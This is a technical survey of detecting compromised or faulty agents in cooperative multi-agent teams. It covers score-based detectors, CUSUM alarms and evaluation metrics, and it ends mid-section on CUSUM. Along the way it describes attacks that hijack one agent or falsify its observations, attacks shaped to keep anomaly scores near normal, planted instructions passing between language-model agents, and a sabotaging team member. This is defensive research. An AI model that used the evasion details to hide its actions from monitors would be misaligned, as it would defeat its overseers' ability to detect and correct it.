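# Detecting anomalous or malicious teammates from their behavior in multi-agent systems

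## What it means to detect a bad teammate

A multi-agent system is a group of software agents, robots or controllers that act in the same environment. In a cooperative system, the members share a goal. For example, traffic lights may work together to keep traffic moving in a district, drones may search an area, and programs built on large language models may divide up office work. Each member usually sees only part of the situation and relies on the others to do their part. Detecting a bad teammate means noticing, from what a member does and says, that it has stopped doing its part. The observer can be another member of the team or a separate monitor.

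Control engineers worked on the problem before machine-learning researchers did, using equations that describe how a healthy system moves. Work on teams that learn their behavior by trial and error came later. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) were, to their knowledge, the first to study such teams under attack, in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

### A team of five

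*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) uses small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II to test learned teams. In one scenario, two Stalkers and three Zealots (two types of soldier) fight an identical group controlled by the game's built-in script. Each unit on the learned team follows its own policy, a rule that maps what it has observed so far to its next action. The policies are trained with cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to maximize one shared reward, here for damage dealt, enemies killed and battles won. After training, no central controller directs the units.

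Each unit observes a circle of radius nine around itself. For every living ally inside the circle, it receives the distance, relative position, health, shield, unit type and last action. It receives nothing about allies outside, so a distant teammate looks the same as a dead one. The units can move, attack, stop or do nothing, and none of these actions sends a message.

In other teams, members can observe different things about each other. *Resilient robot teams* (Bossens, Ramchurn and Tarapore, 2022) separates explicit communication, such as a sensor reading that one robot transmits to another, from implicit communication, such as a gesture or an object left for others to find. In a team of language-model agents, almost everything passes through text and tool calls (requests to run a program, read a file or query a service), and a monitor can log all of it. The outcome of the task is often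 visible too, but it depends on the whole team, so a monitor can't tell from a failure alone which member caused it.

Lin and colleagues trained this StarCraft team and then took control of one Stalker. The win rate fell from 98.9% to zero (their results table gives the baseline as 99.8%). The Stalker left the group at the start, hid until its side was nearly beaten, then walked towards the enemy and usually backed away again once in sight. A human spectator would spot this in seconds, but it is harder for the four teammates because they can't see what the Stalker does outside their sight ranges.

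The papers on learned teams describe such a set-up as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$ that no agent observes in full. Each agent $i$ receives an observation $o^i_t$ and chooses an action $a^i_t$ based on its own observations and actions so far. The agents' joint action $\mathbf{a}_t$ moves the environment to $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ and gives the whole team a shared reward $R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$. Training aims to maximize the expected sum of $\gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

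This model does not account for a bad member. An attack changes only one part of it: the attacker, rather than the compromised agent's own policy, chooses that agent's action. In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán define the observer's task in the same terms. Agent $i$ needs a function that takes its own observations and agent $j$'s actions so far, and returns 0 if the sequence is normal and 1 if it is not.

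### Ways for a teammate to be bad

A faulty agent deviates without intending harm, because something such as a sensor or motor is broken. A compromised agent's actions or messages are controlled or altered by an attacker. The attacker can alter the agent's actions without controlling them directly. In a variant of their attack, Lin and colleagues left the Stalker's policy unchanged and falsified only its observations, which reduced the team's reward by 10.62 points, compared with 10.65 under direct control. A malicious agent acts to harm the team's goal, whether an attacker took it over or someone built it that way.

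An unconventional agent is competent and shares the team's goal, but it follows conventions that its teammates never learned. For example, a driver might flash the headlights to mean "go ahead" among drivers who read the signal as "I am coming through". Research on ad hoc teamwork, in which agents must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, studies this case. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from the problem of adversaries, because ad hoc partners have common goals while an adversary's goal conflicts with the team's.

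Much of the literature groups faults and attacks under the word "Byzantine", which comes from distributed computing. A Byzantine member may do anything, for any reason. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) adds that such a member is dangerous because it keeps acting and appears to work. The grouping makes sense for anyone who wants a guarantee against the worst case. Faults can also do as much harm as attacks. When Lin and colleagues made the Stalker act at random, roughly as a badly broken unit might, the team won only 3.4% of its games. But this means the size of the damage is little evidence of its cause, and different causes need different remedies. A broken camera needs recalibration, a hijacked robot needs to come off the network, and an unconventional partner may only need time.

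### Noticing, naming, explaining

The term "detection" is used for three tasks, and a method that does one may be useless for another. Detection in the narrow sense means noticing that something is wrong. Identification means determining which teammate is responsible, and diagnosis means finding out why it deviates.

A method can identify a faulty teammate without identifying the fault. Bossens and colleagues describe robots that flash a light and expect their neighbors to flash in step. If a neighbor fails to do so, the others know that it is faulty, but not whether the trouble lies in its light, its light sensor or its motors. By contrast, in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025) point out that detectors designed for a single agent, which look for oddities in that agent's own observations, could at best alert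 its teammates to a possible attack without identifying the victim.

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar ladder for language-model teams. The lowest level is detecting that the team's final output violates the user's request. The next is tracing the error to a particular agent or tool. The highest is detecting a failure that arises from a chain of steps across several agents, for example when a planted instruction passes from one agent to another and each handles it in a way that looks reasonable on its own. In that last case there may be no bad teammate, and a detector that must always name one will blame the wrong agent.

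### Why tolerating a bad member does not replace finding it

A team can also train to withstand bad members without detecting them. In robust training, agents practice against simulated attacks until their policies work despite the attacks. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train agents under disturbances that break up their coordination. They report better results than earlier robust methods, even when some team members are missing.

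Kazari and colleagues grant that such training softens the harm "to some extent" but object that it gives no situational awareness. The other agents do somewhat better, yet nobody learns that an attack is under way or which member to remove, so the compromised member keeps its access and its share of the work. Someone who runs a fleet of drones would want to know which one to ground, even if the fleet can still get home with it.

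Tolerance also has drawbacks when there is no attacker. Li and colleagues give every agent a hidden type, either cooperative or adversarial. Ordinary cooperative training assumes that every agent is cooperative, while some robust methods assume that every agent is adversarial. The second assumption can make agents overly cautious, since an attacker rarely controls the whole team. In Li and colleagues' method, each agent keeps a belief about the others' types and updates it from what it observes, so it can cooperate with probable allies and guard against a probable adversary. This improves on assuming everyone is adversarial because updating the beliefs is a partial form of detection.

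Something similar seems to happen in language-model teams. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams ranked items in two survival exercises while one member was given the worst possible ranking and told to sabotage the result. Performance barely dropped. The paper hypothesizes that discussion dilutes any view far from the group's, and the same dilution kept the teams from using their real experts. If that is right, the teams resisted the saboteur by discounting all outliers, whether good or bad.

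How much faulty members harm a team also depends on how its members are connected. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), error-prone members reduced a hierarchical team's performance by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. Letting agents challenge each other's outputs, and adding an inspector that corrects messages, recovered up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors. This works well for the task at hand, but correcting messages does not by itself remove the faulty agent, so the corrections have to continue as long as that agent stays on the team.

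Sometimes, however, nobody can observe what a member really did. Sun and Wang study a team whose learner knows the planned actions, the rewards and the resulting states, while hidden members may secretly swap their planned actions for others. Their learner never identifies the compromised members but learns to plan against the harm they could do, which may be the best available approach here. Its guarantee is still limited. Sun and Wang construct two situations that produce identical records under the same mild attack, and whatever the learner does, its policies stay far from the safest possible in at least one of them. An attacker who holds back while the team is learning can therefore leave the team unprepared for the worst harm the attacker could do.

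A team needs tolerance as well as detection, because it has to keep working both before and after the alarm. A team that can work without one of its members can much more easily act on a detector's verdict. In *BARD-MARL*, a study of detection among learned traffic-light controllers, Murimi (2026) asks researchers to report coordination, detection and mitigation separately, so that a good score on one isn't mistaken for evidence about the others.

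### Counting hits, false alarms and delay

Most detectors produce an anomaly score, which measures how far the observed behavior departs from what the observer expected, and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Some papers instead use a normality score, where low values are suspicious. The true-positive rate is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that it flags. A case may be an episode (one complete run of the task), a time step or an agent, and rates based on different kinds of case are not comparable. Kazari et al. (2025) count episodes.

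Suppose a detector watches 100 episodes with a compromised agent and 400 without. The counts below are invented.

| Threshold | Attacked episodes flagged (of 100) | Normal episodes flagged (of 400) | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Median detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 4 | 60% | 1% | 30 steps |
| Middle | 85 | 20 | 85% | 5% | 18 steps |
| Lax | 97 | 80 | 97% | 20% | 9 steps |

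Detection delay is the time between the start of the misbehavior and the alarm. It matters because, as Sun and Wang stress for agents that act on a shared environment, the executed action does the damage and later screening cannot undo it. An alarm threshold that is easier to cross shortens the delay and produces more hits, but also more false alarms.

To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold and take the area under the curve, or AUC. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Connecting the three invented points and the corners where the detector flags nothing or everything with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.96. This means a randomly chosen attacked episode would receive a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one about 96% of the time.

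That number doesn't reflect delay, so an alarm on the last step of a lost battle counts as much as one on the third. It also doesn't reflect how rare attacks are. If only one episode in 100 involves an attack, then over 10,000 episodes the middle threshold yields 85 true alarms and 495 false ones, so about six in seven alarms are false. An AUC also applies only to one detector, one attack and one environment. Murimi's traffic-light detector reached 0.843 on a grid of 25 agents when the attack flipped what agents observed, and 0.982 on a grid of 100 when it forced fixed actions.

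### What a detector has to start from

Every detector needs a standard of normal behavior. In control systems, this is often a set of known equations. Learned teams have no such equations, so Kazari and colleagues train networks on normal runs to predict each teammate's next action. For language-model agents, He and colleagues compare each agent's behavior with its declared role and permissions, so an agent that calls a tool outside them stands out. Robots can use each other as the standard. In a method described by Bossens and colleagues, a robot that detects a change checks whether the others are going through it too, and suspects a fault only if they are not. This avoids false alarms when a change affects every robot, but a healthy robot alone on a slippery patch of floor can still look faulty.

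A detector's expectations of normal behavior can also become wrong. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) presents a detector that compares language models' internal activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) with a prototype built from known-good runs. The detector updates the prototype gradually as the team works, partly to keep an undetected compromised agent from distorting it.

The observer must also have some view of the teammate. Kazari and colleagues (2025) formally require that, for every agent, at least one other agent has access to the sequence of its actions. This access may be indirect, as when a drone infers a neighbor's maneuvers from its changing position. In two of their four test environments, only adjacent agents can observe each other. Their earlier formulation assumes the observer knows the teammate's action at every step, which may be too strong an assumption for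 a game in which a hiding Stalker drops out of sight.

Finally, detection requires an assumption about how many members are sound, since a compromised observer can stay silent or accuse the innocent. Li and colleagues assume one attacker per episode, who cannot switch targets midway. Kazari and colleagues also assume one compromised agent, though their detector still worked well in 2025 tests against two at once in two environments. He and colleagues assume that no attacker can compromise the monitor, which has privileged access to the team's records. Some robot swarms have neighbors vote on who is faulty. This assumes that compromised robots don't outnumber sound ones in any neighborhood, since they could then vote out a sound robot.

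## Scoring a teammate against its predicted actions

An observer that can predict a teammate's next action can measure how far the teammate's actual behavior departs from the prediction. Much of the work on detection in learned teams starts from this idea.

*LSTM-Based Anomalous Behavior Detection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lischke, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this method. It combines two recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step and keep a memory of earlier steps. One network learns to label behavior as normal or anomalous from data in which about half the examples come from attacks. The other predicts each agent's actions from the recent states and actions of the whole team, and an action counts as normal if its predicted probability is above a fixed cut-off. The cut-off was 0.10 in tasks with five possible actions and 0.05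 in a StarCraft II battle with nine. The detector found between 83% and 99% of the anomalies, but when the attack covered only a quarter of an episode, its precision (the share of flags that are correct) fell as low as 28%.

This design is hard to deploy because no single member observes the state and actions of the whole team, and future attacks may not resemble those in the training data. In 2023, Kazari and colleagues introduced a detector that needs neither a view of the whole team nor training on similar attacks. Later papers have reused it and compared their own methods with it.

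### Predicting the next action

Kazari and colleagues freeze every agent's policy in a trained team and have the team play 20,000 ordinary episodes. They use these episodes to train a separate predictor for each pair of an observer $i$ and a teammate $j$. The predictor takes the observer's observations and actions so far in the episode and outputs a probability for each action available to the teammate at that step.

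The predictor never receives the teammate's own observations, so it has to infer the teammate's action from the observer's history. In the StarCraft battle, a Zealot that observes a nearby Stalker's health, position and last action may be able to predict that the Stalker will keep firing. The predictor is trained as a classifier, with the observer's history as the input and the action the teammate really took as the label. It is a gated recurrent unit, a fairly simple recurrent network, and its memory summarizes the episode so far in 64 numbers for the five-unit StarCraft team and 128 for the other teams in the study.

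This procedure doesn't require examples of attacks. It also applies whether an attacker controls the teammate's actions or only falsifies its observations, because the other agents have the same evidence either way.

The method depends on access to the action the teammate actually carried out. If only the planned actions are available, as in Sun and Wang's setting, a teammate that secretly swapped in a different action would score as normal.

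### Scoring the action taken

At each step the observer takes the probability that the predictor gave to the teammate's actual action, divides it by the probability of the likeliest action, and takes the natural logarithm. The normality score is the average of these values over the last $w$ steps:

$$c^{ij}_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{l=t-w+1}^{t} \log \frac{p^{ij}_l(a^j_l)}{\max_{a} p^{ij}_l(a)}$$

Here $p^{ij}_l(a)$ is the probability that observer $i$'s predictor assigns to action $a$ at step $l$, and $a^j_l$ is the action teammate $j$ took. Until $w$ steps have passed, the average covers the steps so far. The observer treats the teammate as compromised once the score falls below a threshold.

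Suppose the predictor gives three actions the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the teammate takes the most likely action, the ratio is 0.6/0.6 and the step scores 0, the highest possible score. The second action has a ratio of 0.3/0.6 and scores −0.69. The least likely action has a ratio of 0.1/0.6 and scores −1.79.

The score divides by the maximum probability to account for steps where the predictor is unsure. If ten actions are equally reasonable and each has a probability of 0.1, a teammate that picks one of them has done nothing odd. Without the division, that action would score log 0.1 = −2.30, the same as the least likely action in the first example, even though the teammate there passed over an option six times as likely. With the division, the ten-way choice scores 0 and the other still scores −1.79. The fixed cut-off of Lischke and colleagues treats the two cases the same because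 it depends only on the probability of the action taken.

Because of this leniency, the method tends to miss attacks rather than raise false alarms when the observer can't predict its teammate. A predictor that has learned nothing gives every action the same probability, so every action scores 0, including the attacker's. Kazari and colleagues saw this in a predator-prey game, where the predicted actions were almost equally likely for the first few steps and the scores stayed around 0 whether or not an attack was under way.

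A single low score is weak evidence that a teammate is anomalous. In the three-action example, a healthy teammate that follows the predicted probabilities still takes the least likely action one time in ten. Its long-run average score is 0.3 × (−0.69) + 0.1 × (−1.79), or about −0.39, while a teammate that picks among the three actions at random averages −0.83. Averaging scores over a few dozen steps is usually enough to tell the two apart. Standard tests for whether data fit a distribution, such as Pearson's chi-square test, don't apply directly because they compare many observations with one fixed distribution, and here the predicted distribution changes at every step.

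### Results against attacks that ignore the detector

Kazari and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. Two were StarCraft battles, one with the five-unit team described earlier and one with ten units. The other two were a predator-prey game, in which three agents hunt a prey, and a foraging task, in which five agents collect four food items on an eight-by-eight grid. In each task, they compromised one agent and let the others observe it. They counted an episode as detected if any observer raised an alarm. They ran 400 episodes for each attack and, for the results below, averaged the score over the whole episode so far.

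The action attack replaces the compromised agent's choices with those of a policy trained to minimize the team's reward. The observation attack is Lin and colleagues' variant, which falsifies observations. Neither attack accounts for the detector. The AUCs were as follows.

| Attack | StarCraft, 5 units | StarCraft, 10 units | Predator-prey | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action attack | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.979 |
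| Observation attack | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.873 |

The StarCraft figures are close to perfect partly because detection is easy in that game. A unit has more than ten possible actions, and the predictor gives some of them a very low probability. An attacker that isn't trying to avoid detection soon picks one of those, and a single such choice lowers the average a lot. Predator-prey has only five actions, so an attacker has fewer ways to stand out.

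These AUCs also come from attacks that begin at the first step. When the attack began at a random point in the first half of the episode, detection became considerably harder in the ten-unit StarCraft battle because the average still included many steps of normal behavior. The later start made little difference in predator-prey, where the first few steps carry almost no information.

An independent group has since run the same detector on other tasks, with weaker results. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, used it to measure how detectable several attacks were in four StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two navigation games. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks found and runs from 0 to 1, was 0.61 to 0.79 for the Lin attack and 0.65 to 0.81 for an attack that controls one agent's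 actions directly. The detector easily caught only an attack that disturbed every agent's observations at once, with a score of 0.82 to 0.92.

These F1 scores aren't comparable with an AUC of 0.999, since F1 depends on the threshold, which Chen and colleagues don't report. A badly placed threshold could explain much of the gap. Chen and colleagues were also studying attacks, so they had less reason to tune the detector than its inventors did. Still, the tasks were mostly new to the detector, and the 2023 figures probably reflect favorable conditions.

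Chen and colleagues' own attack was the hardest to detect, with F1 between 0.36 and 0.71. At each step it targets whichever agent seems most damaging to mislead, and its training does not involve the detector. The two lowest scores came from the two largest StarCraft battles, probably because the normality score follows one teammate over time. If the attacker spreads its interference over 27 units, each unit's average contains only a few bad steps.

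### Continuous actions

Robots and power equipment often have continuous actions instead of a list of options. A walking robot, for example, sets the force on each joint to any value within a range, so its action is a vector of $d$ real numbers. One way to apply the 2023 method is to cut each dimension into a few intervals and treat every combination as a separate action. The predictor then needs one output per combination. With three intervals per dimension, that is $3^5 = 243$ outputs for five dimensions and almost 20,000 for nine.

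In their 2025 paper, Kazari and colleagues instead have the network predict a multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve extended to several dimensions. It has a mean vector $\mu$, which is the most likely action, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. The network outputs a lower triangular matrix $L$, and $\Sigma$ is computed as $LL^\top$, because a matrix output directly might not be a valid covariance. This takes $d$ outputs for the mean and $d(d+1)/2$ for $L$, or 20 in total for five dimensions and 54 for nine. Training maximizes the likelihood, under the predicted Gaussian, of the actions the teammate took in normal runs.

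The score for one step has the same form as before: the logarithm of the density at the action taken, divided by the highest density. A Gaussian is highest at its mean, and the constants in front of the exponential cancel, which leaves

$$z = -\tfrac{1}{2}(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)$$

The product without the factor of −½ is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which is measured in units of the expected spread. In one dimension, it is the squared number of standard deviations between the predicted and actual values, so the same error lowers the score less when the prediction is more uncertain. Suppose the predictor expects a piston to move by 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the piston moves by 0.5. The movement is three standard deviations off and scores −4.5. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it would be one standard deviation off and score −0.5.

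The Gaussian version also fixes a weakness of the discrete score. In the three-action example a healthy teammate averages −0.39, while in the ten-way choice it averages 0, so one threshold is strict in some situations and loose in others. With a Gaussian the average is always the same. To derive it, let $x = \Sigma^{-1/2}(a-\mu)$, which rescales the deviation by the expected spread. If the teammate's actions follow the predicted Gaussian, $x$ consists of $d$ independent standard normal numbers, and

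$$z = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_d^2\right)$$

The square of a standard normal number has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. Multiplying by −½ changes the mean to $-d/2$ and the variance to $2d/4 = d/2$, because variance scales with the square of a constant factor. Neither depends on $\mu$ or $\Sigma$, so a healthy piston with $d = 1$ averages −0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.71 in every situation. The piston that scored −4.5 was more than five standard deviations below that average.

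Because the healthy average is known in advance, Kazari and colleagues can look for a lasting shift away from it using CUSUM, a procedure that adds up small deviations over time. Their detector looks for shifts in both directions, so it can also catch a teammate that always takes the most likely action. Under the 2023 rule, that teammate scored a steady 0 and could never trigger an alarm, although a healthy teammate would sometimes do something else.

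To check the Gaussian assumption, Kazari and colleagues compared the average score of healthy agents with $-d/2$ in four tasks. The predicted values were −2, −2.5, −4.5 and −0.5, and the measured ones were −2.010, −2.490, −4.441 and −0.508. The close match shows that the networks learned the spread of the actions well. It is weak evidence that the actions are Gaussian, because any distribution with the right mean and covariance, even one with two separate peaks, would give an average score of $-d/2$. Only the score's variance, $d/2$, depends on the Gaussian shape. The detector's performance is better evidence for the Gaussian assumption.

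### Results on four continuous tasks

The 2025 tests used four tasks from PettingZoo, a public collection of multi-agent environments. In Multiwalker, five two-legged robots carry a package together. Tag is a predator-prey game with three predators. In World Comm, four agents chase an opponent that can hide in forests, and one of the four directs the others with a nine-dimensional action. In Pistonball, ten pistons push a ball across the screen, and each observes only an image of its surroundings. Kazari and colleagues trained the predictors on 5,000 normal episodes for Multiwalker and Pistonball and 20,000 for the other two, then ran 500 episodes with each attack and 500 with no attack.

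Each cell in the table gives the AUC of the Gaussian detector, followed by that of the quantized version of the 2023 method. The gradient attack shifts each normal action slightly in the direction that lowers the compromised agent's own value estimate.

| Task | Reward-minimizing attack | Random actions | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | 0.996 / 0.972 | 0.995 / 0.855 | 0.674 / 0.566 |
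| Tag | 0.993 / 0.948 | 0.843 / 0.893 | 0.653 / 0.858 |
| World Comm | 0.995 / 0.821 | 0.677 / 0.713 | 0.884 / 0.913 |
| Pistonball | 0.999 / 0.758 | 0.997 / 0.970 | 0.581 / 0.554 |

The Gaussian detector is nearly perfect against the attack trained to do the most damage, while the quantized detector falls well behind in two tasks. Results against random actions and the gradient attack are more mixed, with the quantized detector doing better against both in Tag and World Comm. Kazari and colleagues' explanation for the gradient result is that a slight change to an action may be too small for a distance measure to detect but can still move the action into an interval to which the predictor assigns low probability. They don't offer a similar explanation for random actions.

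Their general explanation for the weak results is that these attacks do little harm because they stay close to what the agent would have done anyway. This fits the gradient attack fairly well, but not random actions in Tag, which reduced the team's reward nearly as much as the reward-minimizing attack did and still produced an AUC of only 0.843.

The quantized detector may also have been at an unfair disadvantage in Pistonball. The output counts given for Tag and World Comm imply three intervals per dimension. If Pistonball also used three, the detector could only register roughly "down", "still" or "up". Finer intervals would have added very little computation, since the action has a single dimension, so the gap between 0.999 and 0.758 is weak evidence about quantization in general.

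Another comparison supports monitoring teammates' actions. Kazari and colleagues adapted a single-agent method in which each agent looks for anomalies in its own observations, on the assumption that a misbehaving teammate will disturb them. The method's AUC against the reward-minimizing attack was 0.61 in Multiwalker and 0.55 in Tag, and it did no better than chance against random actions.

Detection depended heavily on the covariance between dimensions. A simpler detector with a diagonal covariance matrix needs only $2d$ outputs because it treats the dimensions as independent. Using it lowered the AUC against random actions from 0.99 to 0.73 in Multiwalker, from 0.84 to 0.53 in Tag and from 0.67 to 0.55 in World Comm.

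For example, suppose that in a two-joint robot's normal operation, each joint's force varies around 0 with variance 1, and the two forces have a correlation of 0.95. An attacker sets one joint to 1 and the other to −1. The full covariance gives this a score of −20, because the two forces almost never differ this much. The diagonal version treats the joints separately. Each is only one standard deviation from its mean, so the score is −1, which is exactly the healthy average for $d = 2$. Random actions also lack the normal correlations between dimensions. Detectors that used Beta or Dirichlet distributions instead of the Gaussian did no better than 0.54 in any of the three tasks.

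Kazari and colleagues also compromised two agents at once in Multiwalker and Pistonball, and counted an episode as detected only if the detector flagged both. The AUC was 0.998 and 0.997 for the reward-minimizing attack, and 0.997 and 0.983 for random actions. Each score covers one teammate and uses a predictor of that teammate's normal behavior, so a second compromised agent doesn't change how the score is calculated. It could change the observers' situation, but that did not noticeably hurt detection in these two tasks.

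### What the predictors cost

Each observer needs a separate predictor network for every teammate it watches, so a team of $K$ agents that all watch each other needs $K(K-1)$ predictors. The five-unit StarCraft team needs 20, a ten-unit team 90 and a 27-unit team 702. The number grows much more slowly when agents watch only their neighbors, as in Multiwalker and Pistonball. Ten pistons in a row need 18 predictors.

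Kazari and colleagues reduce this to $K$ networks by training one predictor per watched teammate and giving each of its observers a copy. For the reward-minimizing attack, the AUCs with shared predictors were between 0.994 and 0.999, within 0.002 of those with separate ones. For random actions, the AUC fell from 0.843 to 0.817 in Tag and rose from 0.677 to 0.713 in World Comm. Kazari and colleagues attribute the occasional improvement to the additional training data that each shared network gets from using every observer's episodes. Sharing works only when the agents' observations have the same size and a similar structure. A team that mixes drones with ground robots would probably need separate predictors.

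A quantized predictor with 20,000 outputs also needs larger hidden layers to train well than the Gaussian version with 54 outputs. Once trained, either version needs only one pass through each network per step and a short calculation. Most of the work is in the thousands of normal episodes needed before the detector can start, and the team must repeat it whenever its policies change.

### Where prediction breaks down

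An observer can predict a teammate's actions only to the extent that its own observations carry information about the teammate's situation. In the 2023 tests, the method had its lowest AUC, 0.873, on the foraging task, and Kazari and colleagues say it was probably limited there partly by a lack of correlation between the agents' observations. They add that some tasks require very specific cooperation. In such a task, a small change in one agent's policy can do a lot of damage while barely changing its anomaly score.

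A related problem arises when several different actions are equally good. Suppose a drone must pass an obstacle on the left (−1) or on the right (+1), and the observer can't tell which it will choose. A Gaussian fitted to these two options has mean 0 and variance 1. Passing on either side then scores −0.5, the healthy average, while flying straight into the obstacle scores 0, the best possible value. A discrete predictor avoids this because it can give left and right a probability of about 0.5 each and straight ahead almost none.

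Kazari and colleagues accept that a single Gaussian would fit poorly in such cases, but they argue that two peaks usually mean the observer lacks information the teammate has, such as which side is clear. Distributed detection would then be difficult with any distribution, and a central monitor that receives everyone's observations might be better. Their argument seems right for teams whose policies are Gaussian, as is common in learned continuous control. But a mixture of several Gaussians could at least give the crash a low score, and the 2025 paper doesn't test one.

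The method also assumes that healthy behavior doesn't change after the predictors are trained. If the team keeps learning after deployment, its members' behavior drifts away from the old predictions and their scores drop without any attack. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It monitors a team during training and tries to flag the episode at which the task changes, for example when the reward function or the color of a landmark changes. Its detectors face the usual trade-off between raising alarms quickly and avoiding redundant ones. A team could use such a monitor to learn that its predictors are out of date, but not to determine whether a particular low score came from an attack.

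### Blaming the right agent

Even with frozen policies, healthy agents can look anomalous when a teammate misbehaves, because they end up in situations that may never have come up in the normal episodes. The detectors of Kazari and colleagues score each teammate separately, so they can identify a suspect. But their AUCs are based on flagged episodes, so they don't show how often a healthy teammate would be flagged during an attack. Murimi measures this more directly. After a run, the BARD-MARL detector gives every traffic light a suspicion score and returns a list of suspects, which Murimi compares with the hidden set of compromised agents.

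*Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the agent that deviated first, called Patient-0. The method measures how sensitive each agent's policy is at the current moment, rather than predicting the agent's actions. It shifts the agent's observation slightly and computes how much the agent's commitment to its preferred action changes beyond what a straight-line estimate would give. A large remainder means that a small change in what the agent observes could change what it does. The first agent whose remainder rises far above its level in healthy runs becomes the initial suspect.

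This suspect can be the wrong one, because a sensitive teammate may react more visibly than the agent that caused the trouble. In one example, a navigation task with five agents, the attack hit agent 3 from step 5 to step 8, but the first alarm came from agent 1 at step 7. A second stage therefore traces the disturbance backwards. It uses the critic, a network that estimates how good a joint action is for a given agent, to compute how strongly each teammate's action affects the estimate for the suspect and whether that effect grows or fades as the action changes further. The method moves from the suspect to the teammate with the strongest growing influence on it, then repeats from there until it finds no stronger source. In the example, this led back to agent 3.

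The first stage alone identified the right agent in 84.0% to 99.1% of cases, depending on the task and the training algorithm, and the two stages together did so in 88.2% to 99.4%. When the first stage picked an agent further down the chain, the second corrected the mistake 70.8% of the time in a StarCraft battle but only 40.1% in the five-agent navigation task, with the same training algorithm in both. Shefin and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly the agents depend on each other. In the navigation task, each agent influences the others only weakly, so there is less evidence for tracing the fault to its source.

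The method needs access to the gradients of every agent's policy and to a critic that covers the joint action, and it assumes that each failure has one source. A developer examining a recorded failure may have this access, but a drone watching another drone does not. Shefin and colleagues did not compare their method with the 2023 detector because, they say, it solves a different problem, so nobody has measured how often action prediction would have wrongly identified the same agents as the source.

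## Turning scores into alarms

An observer that scores a teammate at every step has to combine evidence from several steps before raising an alarm, because healthy teammates sometimes get low scores. With four action dimensions, a healthy teammate's Gaussian score averages −2 with a standard deviation of 1.41, but it falls to −5 or below on about 4% of steps. If the steps were independent, an observer that raised an alarm at any single score of −5 or below would flag about 64% of healthy 25-step episodes.

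### A threshold on a windowed average

The 2023 detector of Kazari and colleagues uses the simplest rule, a fixed threshold on the average of the last $w$ scores.

The threshold depends on the window length. Averaging $w$ independent scores divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{w}$, so a shorter window gives a noisier average and needs a lower threshold to avoid false alarms. In the four-dimensional example, a threshold of −4 on a 5-step window and a threshold of −3 on a 20-step window both lie 3.16 standard deviations below the healthy average. The table shows how long each rule takes to raise an alarm if every score equals its average.

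| Window | Threshold | Teammate drops to −5 | Teammate drops to −3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | −4 | 4 steps | no alarm |
| 20 steps | −3 | 7 steps | 14 steps |

The short window catches the blatant attack sooner but misses the milder one unless noise pushes the average below −4. Kazari and colleagues measured the effect in the ten-unit StarCraft battle by varying the window while holding false positives at 1% of episodes. Short windows led to long delays because the threshold had to be so low.

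Long windows react slowly when an attack starts late. Suppose the observer averages over the whole episode, still with a threshold of −3, and the teammate's score drops to −5 after 60 healthy steps. The average needs 31 more steps to fall below −3, compared with 7 for the 20-step window. Kazari and colleagues saw this delay with the attack that minimizes the team's reward. But the detector caught an attack trained to keep its scores close to normal sooner when that attack started late. Scores are highest at the start of an episode, so the average takes longer to fall below the threshold when the attack begins then.

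### The CUSUM rule

CUSUM, which Page published in 1954, needs no window. It keeps a running sum of deviations from the healthy average and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative. In their 2025 detector, Kazari and colleagues keep one sum for scores that are too low and another for scores that are too high:

$$c^-_t = \max\left\{0,\; c^-_{t-1} + \frac{m - z_t}{\sigma} - k\right\}$$

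$$c^+_t = \max\left\{0,\; c^+_{t-1} + \frac{z_t - m}{\sigma} - k\right\}$$

Here $z_t$ is the score at step $t$, and $m = -d/2$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{d/2}$ are the mean and standard deviation of a healthy teammate's score for $d$ action dimensions. The slack $k$ is subtracted at every step. Both sums start at zero, and the observer flags the teammate when either exceeds its threshold.

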